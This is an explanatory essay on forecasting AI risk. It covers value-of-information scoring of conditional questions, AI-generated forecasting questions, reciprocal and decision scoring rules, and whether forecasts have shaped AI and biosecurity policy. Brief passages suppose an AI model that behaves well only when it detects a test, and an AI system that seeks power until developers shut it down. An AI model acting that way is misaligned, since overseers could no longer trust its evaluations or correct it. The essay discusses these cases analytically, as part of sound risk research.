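Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular platform questions (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. The table shows scores for some of the questions, as average percentages of the maximum.

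| Question | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel or the internet | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
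| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI says it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence (platform) | 2027 | 0.28% | not asked |
| AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet (platform) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |

Popular questions about AI-made films and about language models playing chess scored 0.00%. McCaslin and colleagues point out that people on forecasting sites often choose questions because they are interesting in themselves, so it isn't surprising that a deliberate search for informative questions did better.

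The interviews also produced a different mix of topics. About a third of the interview questions concerned alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, compared with 18% of a larger set of 265 platform questions. Harm from AI also accounted for about a third, compared with 10% of the platform set. AI progress and investment remained the largest topic, at 59% compared with 72% on the platforms. Many questions counted under more than one topic. This shift fits the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and worried experts, which found that progress in AI abilities would barely change either side's view of the risk.

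The experts learned much more from distant questions than from near ones. Questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum for them, compared with 0.63% for those resolving by 2030 (p = .043). The superforecasters' averages for the two periods were almost the same. So the conflict between rigour and relevance remained even with a method designed to find useful early signs, at least for the people most worried about AI.

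### How far to trust the ninefold difference

Much of the top 2030 question's score came from the one superforecaster in the worked example. The other seven averaged about 0.5% of the maximum on it. Without that one answer, the average for all the 2030 interview questions would fall by about a third, but they would still score well above the platform questions. The 6.34% for the top question overall also depended heavily on one person.

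How the questions were selected is a bigger problem. The superforecasters' own quick ratings helped decide which interview questions they would study closely, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. McCaslin and colleagues also included two interview questions picked at random from the bottom half of the ranking. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the leading platform questions. The ninefold difference therefore describes some of the best questions from an expensive process, and the average for all 75 could be much lower.

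A question's wording can affect even whether a given answer raises or lowers an estimate. The experts thought extinction would be more likely if AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life. This surprised a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, because such a shock might push governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question. It added that the worried participants in the 2023 collaboration had said escalating incidents with many deaths or great damage would lower their estimates, mostly for the reason the commenter gave.

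The forecasters' beliefs also moved for reasons that none of the questions captured. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, years before the questions were due to resolve, one superforecaster went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. Many participants struggled at first to give consistent numbers. Their answers implied that the event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone. Nobody knows yet whether people's beliefs will move as they predicted, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking them again once the 2030 questions resolve. Some of the questions are open to the public on Manifold and in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

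### A question can be informative and change nothing

The answer to a high-VOI question should change someone's beliefs, but it may not change what they do. Suppose the risk of an AI disaster is 2%. A policy costing 5 would prevent a loss of 100, so it is worth adopting if the risk is above 5%. A government can learn the answer to one of two questions before deciding whether to adopt the policy.

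The answer to question X will move the risk estimate to 4% or to 0%, with equal chance. The answer to question Y has a 10% chance of moving it to 8%, and will otherwise lower it to about 1.3%. For each question, the probability-weighted average of the possible estimates must equal the current estimate of 2%.

| | VOI | Share of maximum | Highest possible risk afterwards | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
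| X | 0.0141 | 14% | 4% | 0 |
| Y | 0.0064 | 7% | 8% | 0.3 |

X has over twice the VOI of Y. But 4% is still below the threshold, so the government will do nothing whichever answer it gets, and X is worth nothing to it. If Y moves the risk to 8%, the government will pay 5 to avoid an expected loss of 8, which saves 3. That happens a tenth of the time, so Y is worth 0.3.

The name is confusing because decision analysts normally use "value of information" for the last column. The software package *chjackson/voi*, for example, calculates that quantity from a model of the decision. Knowing for certain whether the disaster would happen would be worth 1.9 to this government. It would then adopt the policy, at a loss of 5, only in the 2% of cases where the policy was needed, which would reduce its average loss from 2 to 0.1.

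The Forecasting Research Institute's measure, VOI, is connected to decisions. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows that Kullback–Leibler divergence matches the value of information to somebody with some decision to make, while the plain distance between the old probability and the new one doesn't match it for any decision. Like the log score, VOI adds up the decision value for users at every threshold, with extra weight on thresholds near 0% and 100%. X is worth more than Y to users with thresholds below 3%, and Y is worth more to those between 3% and 8%. VOI is a sensible measure for a research institute that doesn't know who will use its questions, but a government with a threshold of 5% can do better by choosing questions for their value at that threshold.

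VOI can also identify questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the answer to a second question would either double the risk that remained after X or reduce it to zero, with equal probability. On its own, this question would also be worth nothing to the government. With the answers to both, there is a 25% chance that the risk reaches 8%, and the pair is worth 0.75. The government would miss this pair if it discarded every question that had no decision value on its own.

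The same check can be applied to the study's own results. Seven of the superforecasters rated combinations of the best questions, starting from an average risk estimate of 0.94%. They gave a 2.8% chance that experts would judge extinction-level pathogens to be feasible and that AI would have killed a million people without an adequate response. If both were true, their average estimate of the risk was 6.2%. Those two answers together could therefore change the decision for a policy with a threshold of 5%, but not for one with a threshold of 10%, at least on the superforecasters' average figures.

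### Questions written by AI

Twenty-four interviews and 75 sets of rules take a lot of work, and AI systems can now do some of it. An early effort, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), drew 2,621 questions from news articles and had a model write another 1,000 by imitating examples. The system in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* did its own research on the web. In the autumn of 2025, its agents turned 2,500 news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 draft questions, and other agents checked them and kept 1,499. In January 2026 the system resolved the questions. After a human expert checked 100 of them, the researchers estimated that about 96% were usable and that the system had resolved about 95% correctly. By comparison, Metaculus has historically cancelled about 8% of its questions, which people write.

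These figures are good for rigour, but the system did not aim for relevance to decisions. The paper lists relevance as a secondary quality because it depends on who is deciding. The researchers sorted the questions into twelve topics, none of which was AI, and left for future work questions about what would follow if a policy were enacted. The system also wrote questions about whether large institutions would carry out announced plans within about three months, and the answer was almost always no.

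In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems can find informative questions. For each of 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket, eight models each wrote a smaller question that should resolve within a given 30-day period. The researchers then measured how far the market price moved around the time the smaller question resolved, using the same divergence as the conditional-trees study but with base-2 logarithms, which give a result in bits. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Picking a random moment in the period would have averaged 0.007, and picking the biggest price movement with hindsight 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than a random moment. The strongest models of late 2026 were not tested but would probably do better, since scores correlated closely with general ability.

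A question's wording greatly affected its score. Traders in one market were betting on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The price moved sharply on the day of the arrests, so Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted, and DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits.

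A price can move for other reasons, so a movement doesn't prove that a question is useful. Dai and colleagues therefore gave three other models the answers to the smaller questions and asked them to forecast the original ones. The answers to Claude's questions improved the models' average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's questions had done nearly as well on price movements but improved the forecasts much less. Many of its high-scoring questions were about announcements and statements of intent, which can move a market without giving much evidence of what will happen.

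### Writing a question for a regulator

A regulator can avoid collecting informative but useless answers by starting from its decision. Suppose it must decide by 1 December 2027 whether to require outside security tests of the most capable AI models throughout 2028. The tests would cost $50 million. A major AI-run cyberattack would cost $1 billion, and the tests would stop half of such attacks, so they prevent an average of $500 million per attack. The threshold is therefore 50/500, or 10%. The regulator currently puts the chance of a major attack in 2028 at 6%, so it would not require the tests. (All these figures are invented.)

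The next step is to list what the regulator could learn before December that would take its estimate above 10%. *Dimensionalizing forecast value* similarly recommends asking, before spending time on any question, whether the answer might change one's mind and whether a lot is at stake. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a new record on a cybersecurity benchmark, and that a record would raise the estimate to 8% while no record would lower it to 4%. The regulator can drop that question, even if forecasters follow it closely, because neither answer would take the estimate above 10%.

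A smaller AI-run attack during 2027 looks more promising, but the regulator has to decide how large an attack to ask about.

| Losses of at least | Chance of yes | Risk for 2028 after yes | Risk after no | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 60% | 8% | 3% | 0 |
| $10 million | 15% | 20% | 3.5% | $7.5 million |
| $100 million | 2% | 60% | 4.9% | $5 million |

The $10 million version of the question is worth the most, because a $1 million attack is too common to change the decision and a $100 million attack, though alarming, is unlikely to happen in time. After a yes, the tests would save an average of $100 million and cost $50 million, for a net gain of $50 million. A yes has a 15% chance, so the question is worth $7.5 million. That is also the most the regulator should spend on finding out the answer, for example by paying investigators to establish whether an AI system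 really ran an attack.

The question could then read:

> Between 1 January and 31 October 2027, will an AI-run cyberattack cause losses of at least $10 million? This question resolves yes if, by 15 November 2027, the national cybersecurity agency of any G7 country has stated publicly that an AI system chose and carried out most steps of an attack in this period without human direction, and the agency or the victim has put the losses at $10 million or more. Losses include ransoms, repairs and lost sales, but not falls in share prices. Intrusions by the same system within 30 days count as one attack. If no agency has ruled on a reported attack, a panel of three security researchers, named before the question opens, will decide by majority vote on the evidence published by 15 November. Otherwise the question resolves no.

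The question uses a panel because official sources may stay silent. The betting site Tradesports once asked whether North Korea would launch a missile. North Korea did, but the question resolved no because its rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. Using a panel makes the question somewhat less rigorous, since forecasters also have to guess how three people will vote. An attack in late October may still be unrecognised in mid-November, so a no should reassure the regulator a little less than the table suggests.

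Before opening the question, the regulator should ask several forecasters for their own versions of the numbers in the $10 million row. If most of them think a yes would raise the risk only to 8%, the question has no decision value on their figures, and the regulator should look for another. If they broadly agree with the table, the question can be useful even before it resolves. Suppose the regulator had to decide in July instead. On the table's figures, the risk for 2028 exceeds 10% if the chance of a yes exceeds about 39%, so a forecast of 45% would justify the tests before any such attack had happened.

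## Questions that resolve too late, or only if a policy is adopted

A forecast about AI in 2060 can't be scored for decades, and a forecast of what a licensing law would do can't be scored at all if the law never passes. In both cases, forecasters lose the usual reward for working hard and saying what they believe.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. The organiser recruits people with strong records and splits them at random into two teams that can't communicate. Suppose the question is how likely AI is to kill a million people by 2060. Each team researches and discusses the question, and then each member submits her prediction of the other team's median. Her penalty is the squared difference between her prediction and that median. If she says 4% and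 the other team's median is 6%, the penalty is 0.0004, and she learns this within days.

The forecasters are meant to converge on the most accurate answer, not guess at each other's prejudices. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this answer is the natural one to choose if they all expect the others to aim for accuracy.

Forecasters could also converge on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same forecast of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is an equilibrium, since anyone who departs from it loses the prize.

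If three more conditions hold, the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which people work hard. Bob and Charlie must know that at least one person in the group always does the research in good faith. Everyone must believe that people who do the research will reach the same answer. And the prize must be large enough to justify the effort.

The second condition is hard to meet for AI risk. After months of debate in the XPT, the superforecasters and the experts were still far apart on extinction. Whatever she believes, a forecaster rewarded for matching the superforecasters should say 0.38%, and one rewarded for matching the experts should say 3%. The organiser's choice of panel would therefore largely determine the answer. Karger and colleagues mention a variant, suggested for forecasts about China, in which people predict separately what each of four schools of thought would say. Doing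 this for AI would at least show the disagreement.

### What forecasters have reason to leave out

A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't will score better by ignoring it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This remedy works for published articles but not for an AI company's unpublished safety tests, which perhaps nobody on the other team can see.

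Forecasters may also give too much weight to information that everyone has read. Suppose a famous report puts a risk at 2%, while a forecaster's own research, which she considers equally reliable, points to 6%. Her honest estimate is 4%. She expects the other team's research to point to about 4% on average, so if its members split the difference with the report, their median will be about 3%. To match it, she should say 3%. But the other team will reason the same way about her team and go lower, until everyone repeats the report's 2%. If all the forecasters cared as much about the truth as about the prize, she would stop at about 3.3%.

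The formal model in the 2021 paper avoids this problem by assuming that forecasters start with no shared view and that each gets independent, unbiased evidence. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) offers a different safeguard. It proves that honesty is strictly best when a forecaster's reward depends on a reference forecaster who reports honestly and has seen enough evidence, but the organiser still has to find such a reference forecaster.

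### Two tests, and a shared error

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. They told one randomly chosen group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100 prizes. They told a second group that the prizes would go to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that winners would be picked at random.

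| Prizes for | Median error score (lower is better) | Same, using each person's full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the main measure, there was no clear difference in accuracy between the group rewarded for accuracy and the group scored reciprocally (p = 0.40). On the second measure, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better (p = 0.03). Both groups beat the lottery group. So reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring, at least when they can find a decent answer in five minutes from a link to past data. Forecasters have much less to converge on when the question is about 2060.

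The second test was closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID that year if policy did not suddenly change, and under each of 13 alternative policies. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020, and they ranked a $20 billion vaccine prize last.

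The forecasters' combined median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. That error is more than twice the number of deaths they expected the best policy to prevent. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the country had passed 316,000 by the end of September. A low baseline doesn't prove that their ranking of the policies was wrong. Later research supported parts of the ranking, including the low value of banning only large gatherings. But several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. The order in the tournament was stricter than most real American ones, so these studies don't directly test that ranking.

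Reciprocal scoring can't penalise an error that everyone shares. If both teams rely on the same flawed epidemic model, they will agree closely and collect their prizes. Karger and colleagues accept this in their 2022 report on existential risk, and add that the problem is worse for policy forecasts because no later event can expose the mistake. They suggest pairing each long-range question that will eventually resolve with a reciprocal one, so that researchers can learn how well agreement tracks the truth. Until that has been done over many years, a correlation of 0.83 is mainly evidence that informed people interpret the evidence similarly. Even that evidence may be imperfect, since 7 of the 19 forecasters who answered a later survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

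### How much a policy would reduce the risk

To judge a policy, a government needs the risk without it and the risk with it. The 2022 report proposes comparing policies by the difference, which is the absolute risk reduction:

$$\text{ARR}=P(\text{disaster without the policy})-P(\text{disaster with the policy}).$$

Halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 gives an absolute reduction of 0.05 percentage points, a hundred times as much as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000. If the disaster would cost $L$ and the policy costs $C$, the policy is worth adopting when the reduction is greater than $C/L$.

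The policy that reduces risk most per dollar isn't always the one to choose. Karger and colleagues compare policies that cut a risk by 1% for $1 million, 2% for $100 million and 5% for $1 billion. The first is by far the best value, but a government that can spend $100 million on one of them should prefer the second if the disaster is bad enough.

The obvious way to get the two probabilities is to ask forecasters for the risk if the government adopts the policy and the risk if it doesn't. This can give an answer with the wrong sign. Suppose a government might require licences for advanced AI models next year, and that licensing would halve the risk of a major accident whatever the circumstances. There is a 20% chance that conditions will be dangerous, with AI advancing fast and safety work falling behind. The government would then adopt the rule 60% of the time. In calm conditions it would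 do so only 5% of the time. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Risk in dangerous conditions | Risk in calm conditions | Forecast conditional on the government's choice | Risk if the rule were simply imposed or ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licensing | 20% | 2% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| Licensing | 10% | 1% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Apparent reduction | 10 points | 1 point | −4.0 points | 2.8 points |

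The forecasts in the fourth column are correct. Years with licensing would have more accidents, because three-quarters of them would be dangerous years. A minister who read the column as the effect of licensing would conclude that the rule doubles the risk, when it actually halves it. If an accident costs $10 billion and licensing costs $100 million, the rule needs to cut the risk by one percentage point to pay for itself. It would cut the risk by 2.8 points, but the minister would reject it.

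Karger and colleagues give the example of a steep carbon tax, which could look useless because governments would pass it only once Florida was under water. They suggest asking what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately and nothing else changed. Forecasters can then ignore the politics and estimate the policy's effect.

The estimated benefit of licensing also depends on the baseline. On its present course, this government has a 16% chance of adopting licensing anyway, mostly when it is needed, and the overall risk is 4.4%. Imposing licensing now would lower that risk by only 1.6 percentage points. Both comparisons are legitimate, but two forecasters who used different baselines would seem to disagree about licensing even if they agreed on every number in the table.

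### When the forecast decides what happens

The forecast with the best expected score can also lead to a worse decision when the forecast itself influences that decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the forecast is 90%, these patients get extra care and their chance of dying falls to 20%, but if the forecast is 20%, they don't get it and their chance stays at 90%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, which leaves them without the extra care.

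A forecaster who is asked for the risk both with and without care can answer truthfully, but she can get a better expected score by lying. If she honestly reports a risk of 20% with care and 90% without it, the doctors provide care, and her expected Brier score is 0.16. If she instead claims that care would raise the risk to 95%, the doctors withhold it. Her expected score then improves to 0.09, because only her honest 90% forecast is scored, and nobody can check her false claim against what would have happened with care.

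With rare accidents, forecasters are usually tempted instead to exaggerate a policy's benefit, because a lower risk is easier to predict. Suppose licensing would cut the risk from 5% to 4%, which isn't enough to justify its cost, and the regulator will adopt it only if the forecast cut is at least two percentage points. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.048. If she says the risk without licensing is 7%, the regulator adopts licensing and her expected score improves to 0.038.

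Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that the problem extends beyond the Brier score. No ordinary proper score makes honesty the forecaster's best strategy in every situation where the forecast can influence the choice. If the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no score can strictly reward honesty about the options not taken.

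### What an adviser can be paid to reveal

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result, knowing that the client will follow the advice. They prove that a proper score can strictly reward only an honest recommendation and an honest estimate of how well the client will do on average by following it. If the score also rewards accuracy about particular outcomes, the expert will prefer actions whose results are easy to predict. Under the Brier score, for example, the expert would recommend a project that is certain to fail over a promising one with an uncertain result.

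The scores that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose an AI company asks an expert whether to release a model now or in a month, and offers him shares that each pay $1 per million dollars of profit. The first share costs $1, the second $2, and so on. If he expects a profit of $80 million, he will buy about 80 shares, which reveals his estimate. Owning them also makes him want the company to make the more profitable choice. Nobody may hold a bet that pays off if the project fails, because they would gain by giving bad advice.

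This is a poor fit for a regulator. If only the occurrence of an accident mattered, the expert's figure would give the risk under the option he recommends but not under the other, so the regulator still couldn't calculate the absolute risk reduction. Shares also require a measure of how good every outcome is, which Hudson considers hard to specify. A company can use its profits as the measure, but they leave out most of the harm an accident would do to other people.

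Experts on AI often have a stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules under which such people still do best by forecasting honestly. But the reward has to be big enough to matter to them. An employee whose shares would lose $50,000 if licensing were adopted won't change his forecast for a $100 prize.

### Remedies and their price

Boeken and colleagues show that a client can learn more if the options are known to differ by a minimum amount. Suppose results run from 0 to 1, and the best option beats any other by more than 0.1 on average. The client can pay the expert the result plus a tenth of an accuracy score that also runs from 0 to 1. Recommending a worse option then lowers the expert's average pay from the result by more than 0.1, while a better accuracy score can add at most 0.1, so the expert recommends the best option and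 forecasts it honestly. But regulators often need advice most when the options are close, and the gap between them may then be too small for this scheme to work.

Another of their methods subtracts an estimate of how unpredictable each option was, which removes the forecaster's reward for steering decisions towards predictable options. It needs at least two observed results for every option in use. A regulator could collect these for an inspection rule covering hundreds of models, but not for a single national law.

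Hudson's solution is to make two forecasters compete and to score each relative to the other. Steering the hospital towards an easy prediction then helps both equally, so neither gains on the other. If one falsely claims that care would raise the risk to 95% and the other honestly says 20%, doctors who judge each option by its more favourable forecast will provide care, and the liar will lose by 0.56. Hudson's main proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. A forecaster who knew much more than her rival about unlicensed models would still have a reason to argue against licensing, because she would win more easily if the government rejected licensing.

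Chen, Kash and colleagues showed in 2011 that sometimes choosing at random can reward honesty about every option. For example, the regulator could take the better-looking option 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, then divide the forecaster's penalty by the probability of the option it took. A forecast about the unlikely option is scored only one time in a hundred, but its penalty is then multiplied by a hundred. The forecaster's expected penalty is the same as if the regulator had tested both forecasts, so she can't gain by influencing the choice. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the exact rule, provided they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

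In the licensing example, rejecting the rule costs $180 million on average, so a 1% chance of rejecting it costs $1.8 million. The regulator might accept that loss to get honest forecasts. But suppose the worse-looking option is to release a model with a 10% chance of killing a million people. A 1% chance of releasing it would kill an expected 1,000 people. Lowering the chance to one in a million would reduce this to 0.1, but the regulator would then have to multiply the penalty by a million whenever that option was drawn, and no forecaster could pay it. Hudson also points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. If forecasters suspect that the regulator would ignore the draw, they have the same reason to lie as before.

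Random choice makes more sense for small, reversible decisions, such as which of two inspection procedures to use on each of 200 low-risk models. If the procedures are assigned at random, the choice of procedure is also no longer a sign that a model is dangerous, so the results show the procedure's effect directly.

In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) suggest scoring forecasters on something other than the outcome when a decision is too dangerous to randomise. A regulator could commission a confidential test of a model, ask forecasters to predict the result, and score them on it before deciding. Their scores then don't depend on the decision, so the regulator can always choose the option that looks best. A regulator with no test of its own could score forecasters on how well they predict another forecaster's private evidence,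 which is close to reciprocal scoring.

The method works only if the test is a good indicator of the danger. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, each piece of evidence was independent and pointed to the right answer two times in three. If an AI model behaved well only when it detected a test, its results would not show whether it was dangerous. A forecaster who understood this would still get her best score by predicting that the model would pass.

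## Whether forecasts have changed decisions about AI

Better scores and better questions only matter if somebody acts on the forecasts. An official may cite a forecast about AI without believing it, or may believe it and still not change any plans. An official who does change plans can make things worse if the forecast is wrong. There is plenty of public evidence that people cite AI forecasts but much less that forecasts change decisions, and nobody has publicly shown that a forecast made a decision about AI turn out better.

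### The dispute over funding

In the spring of 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that effective altruists had put nearly $100 million into forecasting with little result. Supporters of other causes could point to hens living outside cages, about 200,000 lives saved from malaria, and AI bills that had passed or nearly passed, but he saw very little comparable evidence that forecasts had led to better decisions. He added that most of the money had gone to platforms and tools, and that if forecasts were so useful, most of it would go to forecasting teams or to markets on important questions.

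The $100 million is a rough total. Abramovitch agreed to correct his post after the Swift Centre, a British forecasting consultancy, denied receiving the millions he had attributed to it. One commenter thought AI-related forecasting received perhaps $10 million a year, and only if projects such as *AI 2027* and METR were counted. Another said a single fund had granted $15.9 million in 2025.

Josh Rosenberg, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, replied that his institute had informed AI companies' policies on how to handle more capable models and had advised senior US national security officials. He could share few details because much of the work was confidential. He also thought Abramovitch had chosen the wrong comparison, because the institute is more like a think tank or a public data project such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are widespread and hard to measure.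 His comparison seems fair, but it doesn't show that the work is worth its cost. Rosenberg said most evaluations of think tanks had disappointed him too.

Rosenberg also conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that the institute had not yet identified which experts to trust. Few of its participants expected AI to transform the world soon, which made it hard to test that view against more gradual ones. He added that forecasts work best alongside detailed research on the same question, which often doesn't exist. He remained unsure whether forecasting research would be useful enough.

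Confidential evidence may be good, but outsiders can't check it. Rosenberg said the institute shares its case studies with its funders, who can judge them. Abramovitch warned that people who work in forecasting tend to overrate its usefulness.

By then the main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had already closed its Forecasting Fund, on 30 March 2026. It still makes some forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. One commenter expected this change to make the grants more useful, since they would presumably have to meet the same standards as those funds' other grants.

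### Accurate forecasts that nobody used

The Swift Centre's executive director, who used to advise on policy at the British Treasury, blames the way forecasters work with government. If a briefing for a minister contains a raw percentage, the minister's office or a senior official will probably send it back as too technical. Senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at, so a precise answer to a question someone else chose is little help to them. In the director's experience, forecasting is most useful when two people in a meeting discover that their probabilities are 40 percentage points apart, a disagreement that words like "likely" had hidden.

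An employee of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, also found while investigating a grant to a security think tank that almost everyone interviewed valued the process of forecasting more than the forecasts. The employee, a superforecaster, knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 65% than to one of 63%. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools suggested that even a rise from 45% to 60% in a candidate's chance of winning an election has no clear policy implications for most people.

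These examples all involve probabilities near the middle of the scale. When probabilities are near zero, as with the XPT's extinction forecasts of 0.38% and 3%, a difference of a few percentage points can determine whether an expensive precaution is worth taking.

The founder of Cultivate Labs has sold forecasting tools to more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks over twenty years. The founder says clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers didn't use the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Managers ignored accurate warnings that products would be late or budgets overspent when acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

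The founder and the Swift Centre's director both sell forecasting services, so they have a reason to blame their customers rather than their product. But if they are even partly right, a fairer leaderboard would have made no difference to many of these organisations.

### A forecast made for policy

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI and epidemics, summarised in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, avoided some of these problems because its questions covered specific dangers and safeguards. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

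| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on sales of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards on AI models included protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer questions it should refuse. The safeguards on DNA were laws requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together, the two sets of safeguards would cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points in the influenza scenario.

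Luca Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* helps to put a price on that. He estimated that AI help for would-be attackers could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, which is also a change of 0.85 points. He valued this at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. His figures imply an average of

$$\frac{12{,}000}{0.0085}\approx 1.4\text{ million}$$

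deaths per epidemic, fourteen times the minimum in the institute's question. If that average is right, the safeguards would be worth about $100 billion a year in the influenza scenario. Even if the risk reduction and the average death toll were each ten times too high, the safeguards would be worth $1 billion a year.

### The date that had already passed

Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. They gave their forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested the models and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025.

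The institute published the forecasts and the test result together, so readers of the study had no reason to rely on the wrong date. Suppose, though, that an official had seen only the forecasts, and that a DNA screening law would take two years to pass and take effect. To have the law in effect by 2030, the official would have started work in 2028, leaving nearly five years between o3's result and the law. If the official had instead planned to start as soon as any model matched the virologists, the gap would have been about two years, provided somebody ran the test promptly.

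The official could also have acted without waiting for the test. By Righetti's figures, a 10% chance of the influenza scenario in a given year would have made the safeguards worth about $10 billion that year. At a cost of $1 billion a year, they would have been worth having well before 2030. The wrong date would have done harm only if the official read "probably after 2030" as "not before 2030".

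Forecasters later made the opposite mistake about how useful AI would be in a laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025.

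| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two results was not statistically significant. The trial's paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reports signs that AI helped people get further through the intermediate steps. Still, an official who took o3's test result as proof that novices could make viruses would have overestimated the danger at the time.

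The second group's forecasts also cast doubt on the conditional estimates. The experts in the first study had put the 2028 risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Months after o3 had done so, the second group's median for 2028 was still 0.3%, even on a broader question that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The groups were not the same, and some forecasters in the second may not have known about o3, but it would be unwise to assume that experts will change their estimates as they say they will.

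These errors could easily mislead an official considering a ban on the most capable models, though they would matter little if the decision were about a cheap safeguard.

### What the documented uses show

The clearest public example of a forecast affecting a decision is a call for proposals for better AI benchmarks from the funder Coefficient Giving. Rosenberg says the XPT partly inspired it. The tournament's forecasts implied that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and that progress on them wouldn't settle disagreements about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving told the institute that this had played a role in its decision, and cited the XPT in its public explanation.

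This use didn't require very accurate forecasts, since the funder only needed to know that the benchmarks would not stay useful for long. The funder might have invited the proposals without the forecasts, and a separate study would be needed to show whether the resulting benchmarks improved anyone's decisions.

Evidence from governments and AI companies is harder to assess.

| Forecasting work | Reported use | What the public evidence supports |
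|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's research | Cited in the International AI Safety Report, RAND reports and major newspapers | Cited |
| ForecastBench | Interested senior US national security officials | Noticed, by the institute's account |
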